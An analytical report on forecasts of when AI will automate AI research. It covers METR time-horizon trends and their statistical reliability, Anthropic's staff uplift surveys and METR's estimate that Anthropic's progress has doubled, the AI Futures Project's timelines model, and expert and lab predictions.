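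An extrapolation from task length treats an agent that can do a week of work as a replacement for a person's week. Tom Cunningham's 2026 "apple-picking" model gives a reason to doubt this. In the model, possible improvements to a training program are like apples on a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply, then get very little from further effort. People are slower but can keep climbing. The best plan is to spend on agents first and then on people, until a better AI model can reach higher branches.

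On this account, an agent's time horizon depends on who has already worked on the problem. An agent may improve code that only people have optimised by as much as a person would in a week. A second agent will find much less to improve in the same code, whereas a second person would still add nearly a full week's worth of improvement.

Cunningham's examples come from attempts to train small language models faster. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code of a small model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's size to a fixed level of accuracy, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records.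 Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two of the improvements made with AI help cut it by around 1% each.

A loose estimate in March 2026 was that agents could advance an optimisation problem by the equivalent of about a month's professional work before they stalled. RE-Bench showed the same pattern in 2024, on a much shorter timescale. The stalling point has therefore moved a long way in two years. The model allows for this, since each new generation of AI finds its own set of easy improvements. With frequent releases, overall progress could look smooth even though each generation stalls. The limit would disappear if AI became as good as people at the difficult improvements too.

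The argument implies that a better model gives a small team a burst of easy improvements, then a wait for the next model. The leading labs get the same burst, usually earlier. To gain on them between releases, the team would need people who can find the improvements that agents miss, who would still be scarce.

### How reliable are the trend and its units?

Many of METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

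Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical analysis. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. As models solved more of the task suite, the results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

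A constant error of this kind moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In the formula, a horizon that is 2.3 times too long makes the forecast date about four months too early at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about eight months too early at seven months. The line could bend if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, because those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than their listed times. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

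A stable trend on METR's tasks may not hold elsewhere. METR has pointed to similar growth on other benchmarks, but a critic writing in Transformer replied that those benchmarks share METR's weaknesses: many of their task times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and labs train their models hard for all of them. If so, the benchmarks' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The internal figures from OpenAI and Google are more independent, and those do disagree.

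Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). He argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale like degrees Celsius on which one unit always represents the same amount. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, require such a scale. A higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

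In METR's data, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, at least over the range where METR has tasks. Models made their fastest gains after passing 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't explain the recent acceleration.

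Lewis's objection rules out claims such as "AI is 50 times as capable" but not a narrower use of the horizon. An hour of human work is a real unit that an employer can care about directly. The formula requires only that the horizon in hours keeps growing at the same rate. That is an empirical bet, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal steps in hours can add different amounts of difficulty. Tasks of several months might need abilities that tasks of several days do not, such as noticing after six weeks that the original plan was wrong.

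The evidence supports using the doubling time to forecast well-specified engineering work that a program can check. It gives much weaker support for forecasts of research as a whole, where the internal horizons are far shorter and may be growing more slowly.

### What a long horizon would give a small team

METR publishes time horizons for public models, so extrapolating from its chart gives roughly the date when a small team could buy access to a model with a given horizon. Most milestone forecasts instead concern a lab's internal models. Open-weight models would follow about four months later if their average lag on Epoch AI's index also applied to time horizons. The best of them would then be a little over one doubling behind, with a horizon of about 18 hours when the leading models had reached 40 hours.

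If agents had a 50% time horizon of one work-year, a team could give them large engineering projects that now take specialists months, such as rebuilding a published training method, adapting it to cheaper chips, or writing software to clean and sort training data. Agents would be most useful on projects with an automatic test of success, because the team could discard failures without an engineer reviewing them. Half of the year-long projects would fail, and without such a test, someone would have to review the work to find the failures.

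A small team would have fewer people than a lab to do that checking, so higher reliability matters more to it, and the 80% horizon may be more relevant than the 50% one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, using the 80% horizon moves the date for reaching a work year from mid-2028 to spring 2029.

A small team whose agents had a long horizon would still lack the unwritten methods of a frontier lab. Agents inside a lab can learn from its code and its records of failed experiments, while a small team's agents would have to rediscover much of this or do without it. A long horizon would also not be enough to show the team which project deserves a year of work. METR's judgement tasks suggest that models are still weak at such questions, and the tasks on its main chart have preset goals.

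METR also measures tasks in hours of human work, without accounting for the compute they use. Once the code works, an engineer might need only an afternoon to launch a training run of 10^26 FLOP. That would be a short task by METR's measure, but a small team could not do it without the chips.

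## How much is AI already speeding up AI research, and what dates follow?

Forecasters can also measure how much AI already speeds up research and extrapolate from that. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI makes staff more productive, while acceleration of progress is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than before. A lab can have a large labour uplift but only a modest acceleration because its progress also depends on compute, so a forecast that confuses the two can be wrong by years.

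### Trials with software developers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, as Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls in a note on productivity at Anthropic. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools. Those tools are long out of date, but the misperception still matters because much of the later evidence on uplift comes from people's own estimates.

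METR's February 2026 update estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues explain that METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. This problem probably gets worse as AI improves, since the developers it helps most give up the most by agreeing to work without it. The trials also weren't designed to measure the speed-up inside a frontier lab, where staff can use unreleased models and run far more agents.

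### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic asks its staff how much its models help them. In September 2025, 30 of the heaviest users of its coding agent, Claude Code, gave a median answer of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. A thread that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong describes another early survey of heavy users, with a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models.

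METR (2026) criticised how Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

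It is also unclear what a respondent means by 4x. Greenblatt describes one straightforward reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is that Anthropic would be just as happy to swap its AI for technical staff who work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. He thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues report that his private estimate for all AI research labour was 1.7x.

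### More code does not mean equally more research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic itself thinks that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what it implies for research, using a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^a × (everything else)^(1 − a).

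Here *a* is the share of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI. If that share was half and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code leads to 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much research.

The overall uplift stays near 2.8 even if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. If they are harder to substitute, researchers would move time away from coding, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. If they are easier to substitute, researchers would spend more time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would be enough.

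Doubts about the code itself weaken the calculation more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting Anthropic's figure by 1.83, the middle of that range, reduces the uplift to about 2.1. Researchers also produce code that they would not have bothered to write by hand and that adds little to their research. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that, after discounting verbosity and low-value code, researchers might be producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would mean an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift was 2.5x, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

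Kwa converts labour uplift into research progress using a rule from Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If compute is unchanged, a 2.8x labour uplift makes research and development 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take a 3.5x uplift. Kwa wrote in July 2026 that this doubling could happen within a year or so.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had already doubled. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage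 quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

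From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff did not all agree.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

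Anthropic's redactions weaken the case that AI caused the acceleration more than the case that the acceleration happened. Outsiders can see and debate the AECI trend, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace were redacted. METR also could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or its details on bottlenecks. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

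Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the central estimate in Anthropic's private report was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

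### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The speed-up may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI's help with research. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's trend changed by a similar amount more than a year later, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Epoch AI likewise attributed the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

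Much of the rise may also have come from one unusually good model. Mowshowitz concedes that a chart of only Anthropic's public models could show a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

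Anthropic said at the time that human researchers had made the identifiable advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that it had interviewed the people involved. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers other possible causes of that spring's jump, including noise in the data, a larger training run and better general skills as an agent. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against the larger run as an explanation for the whole period.

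METR's account is consistent with a human breakthrough starting the acceleration and AI assistance now sustaining it. But the fact that the faster pace has lasted doesn't prove that AI is responsible, because OpenAI's faster trend also lasted. The public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore fairly good, but accepting the 80% share mostly requires trusting METR's judgement.

### How much labour uplift would double progress?

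Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's progress. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra growth has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total, which is 2.5 times as fast if the share is two thirds and 3 times as fast if it is half.

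Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's figures by using a speed-up of 2x to 3x, which requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the uplift needed today might be about 10x.

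Cotra's figure is close to the 12x that staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's figure depends on METR's estimate and a simple formula, and the 12x comes from informal self-reports.

Under the same method, the labour uplift depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is right. Suppose that algorithms account for 60% of normal progress and that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9x estimate then means that AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of nearly 5x, before allowing for easy ideas being used up. The all-developer estimate of 1.4x means that AI has made overall progress 1.3 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 2.4x, almost exactly what Kwa inferred from the amount of code.

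### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to turn such estimates into dates with a model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version, which simulates the leading lab in three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model adds up the work of human coders and AI agents at each level of effective compute. As AI improves, it can do a growing share of coding tasks, until the lab has an Automated Coder (AC). More coding labour lets the lab run more experiments, but only as far as its compute allows.

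In the second stage, AI automates research taste, so the lab learns more from each experiment. The forecasters' median guess is that the best human researchers have about four times as much research taste as typical ones. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

The third stage is feedback on progress. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at research, which leads to better algorithms. Progress speeds up if the AI researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find, and otherwise it slows down. In August 2026 the project began simulating the lab's training runs, because a lab has to train a new model to benefit from a better method. This made the third stage somewhat slower.

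The model needs an estimate of the effective compute at which an AC arrives. AI Futures Project first based this on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an AC would have. In August it added two alternatives. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. The other uses coding uplift, and the forecasters trust it most. All three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They said they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs but might have been biased towards their existing views.

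### A simple extrapolation of uplift

The project also published a version of the uplift method with only three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the model extrapolates uplift minus one, the extra output that AI provides. The time until an AC is

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where *u* is the current coding uplift, *U* is the uplift at which an AC arrives and *d* is the doubling time of the extra output.

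Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra output (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The table shows how the date changes with other inputs. The starting values of 1.04x and 1.2x come from METR's February figures, and the starting value of 4x comes from Anthropic's April survey. A required uplift of 32x is the median in the project's full model.

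| Current uplift | Required uplift | Doubling time, months | Months to an AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.6 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 4x | 20x | 3.6 | 10 | June 2027 |

The required uplift is a guess, but it has little effect on the date. The current uplift affects the date much more, and it is where trial and survey results differ most.

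The doubling time comes largely from the surveys. The rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months implies a doubling roughly every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

If staff exaggerate their extra output by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time is still right. But enthusiasm for AI may have grown along with its abilities. The surveys also report different kinds of figures, since the 1.25x is the median among heavy users of one tool and the 4x is a geometric mean.

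### How the project's dates moved

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Others on the team expected it later and considered the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028. The dates have since moved later once and earlier three times.

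| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The April 2026 revision followed METR's new task suite and strong results from new models. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

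In August the forecasters still disagreed considerably. Halstead's median for an AC was January 2029, between the other two forecasters' medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070 or never. He moved his forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data.

In August, Lifland's median for AI that could replace coders (an AC) was 2030. In November, he thought AI that could replace the best researchers (a SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Because a SAR is harder to build than an AC, his forecast changed by more than the three years between those dates.

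### Why the November update put the SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues identify METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for the change. They estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. METR's figures give that result if AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Applying the 80% multiplicatively gives nearly the same answer (1.9^0.8 = 1.67). In AI 2027, progress doesn't reach that speed until five months later.

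The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate research taste in a straight line at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
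| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Apart from the AI Futures Model, these methods mostly leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates might be too late. They are also far from independent, because nearly all the data come from Anthropic. Two of the methods rely at least partly on what Anthropic's staff report, and two others rely on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

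The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date but is the hardest to trust here. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November below 4%. Selecting the runs that match that speed-up therefore discards nearly all of them and keeps those in which AI was improving unusually fast. This is reasonable if the model is sound and the measurement is accurate, but if the model has a structural flaw, the few remaining runs may be unreliable for predicting what happens next. The forecasters tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

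The measurement is uncertain too. With the all-developer figure, the speedup from AI would be about 1.3x, the top of the 1.15x to 1.3x range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. An estimate that surprised nearly everyone should probably be discounted somewhat towards what they expected, especially when most of the evidence is hidden.

A faster rise in benchmark scores is also little direct evidence about research taste, which a SAR needs. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks. Some separate evidence on taste comes from preliminary results by P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cited in August. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

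In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. A roughly twofold speed-up from more labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress, but compute could still become the limit later. In a revised version, Davidson added that his conclusions take METR's assessment at face value.

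A SAR in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility for the leading lab, but the public evidence doesn't justify much confidence in that year. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

### The project's record

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the project had raised this estimate to 70–90%.

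Progress on individual measures differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew about as fast as in a typical run of the team's model at AI 2027's pace, but only 66% as fast as the team's published curve, which contained an error.

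The scenario was much further off on AI's contribution to software research, the quantity that matters most here. Second Thoughts pointed out that this contribution was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

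The forecasters first thought that AI's contribution to research was far behind the scenario, and later that it was five months ahead. Some of that change must reflect real progress during 2026, but its size also shows how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up before METR's assessment. The project has predicted the general direction of events well, but it has predicted the speed of automated research, which determines the date of a SAR, less accurately.

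### A small team would not get the same speed-up

Anthropic achieved its acceleration with enormous compute and models it had not released. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much compute to run their AI as outsiders do. A small team can buy some of the same labour uplift, but not METR's 1.9x, which measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

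Even if AI increased labour equally at a small team and a frontier lab, the team would remain as far behind as before. The team in the earlier example has a twentieth of a lab's engineers and a hundredth of its compute. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, its research output is √(1/20 × 1/100), or about a forty-fifth of the lab's. A tenfold labour uplift would make both about 3.2 times as productive, leaving the ratio unchanged. If the lab gets a tenfold uplift from its internal models and the team only a twofold uplift from public ones, the team's output falls to a hundredth of the lab's.

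## What do other experts and forecasters predict?

The AI Futures Project is a small group, and most of the evidence behind its November dates came from one company. Other people have forecast automated AI research in surveys, interviews and essays. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they are predicting different events. Almost all of these forecasts are about the leading labs.

### A survey about a threefold speed-up

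In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. The experts had technical experience in AI or a background in forecasting it, and the superforecasters had outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster than before. They considered a rapid speed-up most likely in post-training, improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training.

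This test is demanding because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027. A doubled pace, like the one METR later estimated for Anthropic, would not be enough. If progress in 2027 equaled two years at the 2018–2024 rate, progress in 2028 would have to equal four years at that rate.

The forecasters also gave probabilities on the assumption that AI had passed various tests. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. Both medians would still be only about one in five. Success on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference because many of the forecasters already expected it.

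METR describes the results as only suggestive. Participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and a few people seem to have understood the definitions differently. The experts may also have been an unusual group. Their median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes for society, such as a large rise in the risk of disasters as bad as COVID-19, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of 0.3% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. The events differ, but a gap this large suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on which experts are asked.

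The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to give their 8% less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

### Interviews about a fully automated lab

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how much faster research would go once AI had taken it over. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. The company would also get enough extra compute to run the copies, while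 its compute for training and experiments grew at the usual rate.

The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. Cotra's simple formula, in which labour and compute matter equally, gives a figure near the top of that range. The square root of 900 is 30, so algorithms would improve 30 times as fast. If algorithms account for half to two thirds of progress, overall progress would be roughly 15 to 20 times as fast. Most of the researchers' range is lower, so they apparently expected compute to limit research more than the formula implies.

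One of them said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Another pointed out that small experiments cannot always replace large ones, because some methods only work at scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers works on GPT-3 but might not improve a model as weak as GPT-2.

Researchers were more optimistic about choosing experiments well. One thought that a few experiments are probably worth far more than all the others, so better choices could get more out of the same chips. Small experiments would also speed up more than large ones, since they mostly take up people's time writing code. Another researcher thought that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, is limited by a shortage of talent rather than compute. A small team with good agents would benefit most in these areas.

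Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The five also spoke before labs had agents that could work alone for hours, so they had little experience of what such agents can do.

### Forecasts of full automation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model, using 8 parameters instead of 33. It makes deliberately conservative assumptions and does not rely on fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. In this model, steady growth in compute and better algorithms would be enough to automate AI research without a sudden explosion in AI abilities, about five years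 later than the AI Futures Project now expects.

In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt moved his median date for full automation of AI research from about January 2032 to January 2034. But by April 2026 he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to 26%, as he explained on Redwood Research's blog. He gave AI R&D parity, the easier milestone, a 30% chance by the same date.

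The main reason was that AI agents did better than Greenblatt had expected on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and require few new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but now put the ratio at around 20. Agents do well on these tasks because they can write their own tests and keep improving the program until it passes, so they can usually recover from a bad decision along the way.

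Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed the equivalent of 3 to 12 months. On a hard AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well, they made only between a few days and just over a week of progress. They spent too much time on minor adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas.

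He therefore expects research taste to be the main obstacle. He thinks that at the current rate of improvement, AI is at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human experts. But he believes much of today's progress comes from fairly routine research, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up progress a lot.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. By this she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. At the time, she thought firing them would almost halt progress. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high, but by March it seemed about right to her again.

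In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in March, after METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The latest models have a horizon of about a work week, which is between her two forecasts, so she seems to have been too cautious in January and to have overcorrected in March.

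In her March essay, Cotra also gives a reason why long projects may be easier than they look. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but a year-long software project usually consists of pieces that different people can do at the same time. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI managers might be able to split a project of any size into pieces for other agents. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

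Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most confident of the spring forecasts. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, he gave a 30% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

Clark bases this on how quickly AI has improved at separate parts of the job. The best score on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On an Anthropic task to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

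Clark concedes that AI has not yet produced radically new ideas, but he thinks AI research seldom needs them, because most of it consists of enlarging a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Greenblatt's experience with agents on a hard research task is evidence against relying too much on this argument. Clark's examples also mostly involve skills that a computer can score.

### What the labs want and what they predict

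Clark also quotes goals from two labs. OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026". Google DeepMind's goal has no date and covers only alignment research, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend. The company says that automating this work "should be done when feasible".

A company's goal is weak evidence about when something will happen, although heavy spending on the goal makes it more likely to be met. OpenAI needs outside money for its data centres, and an ambitious target can attract investors and researchers. The word "intern" is also vague enough that OpenAI could easily declare success. Google DeepMind has less need to impress investors because its parent company is profitable. Regulators already watch that company closely, so a cautious statement probably suits it.

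Anthropic has predicted the most, and it has an interest in predicting fast progress. It sells coding agents, which look more valuable if buyers expect AI to do research soon, and fast timelines support its argument that governments should prepare for dangerous AI. But Cotra reports that in early November 2026 the company told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. That statement deserves more weight than an ordinary prediction, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors and because meeting the threshold invites more scrutiny of its safety measures.

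Anthropic predicted AI of roughly human-level general ability by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. He also complained that it was hard to tell how confident Anthropic was, since only some of its statements implied a probability above 50%.

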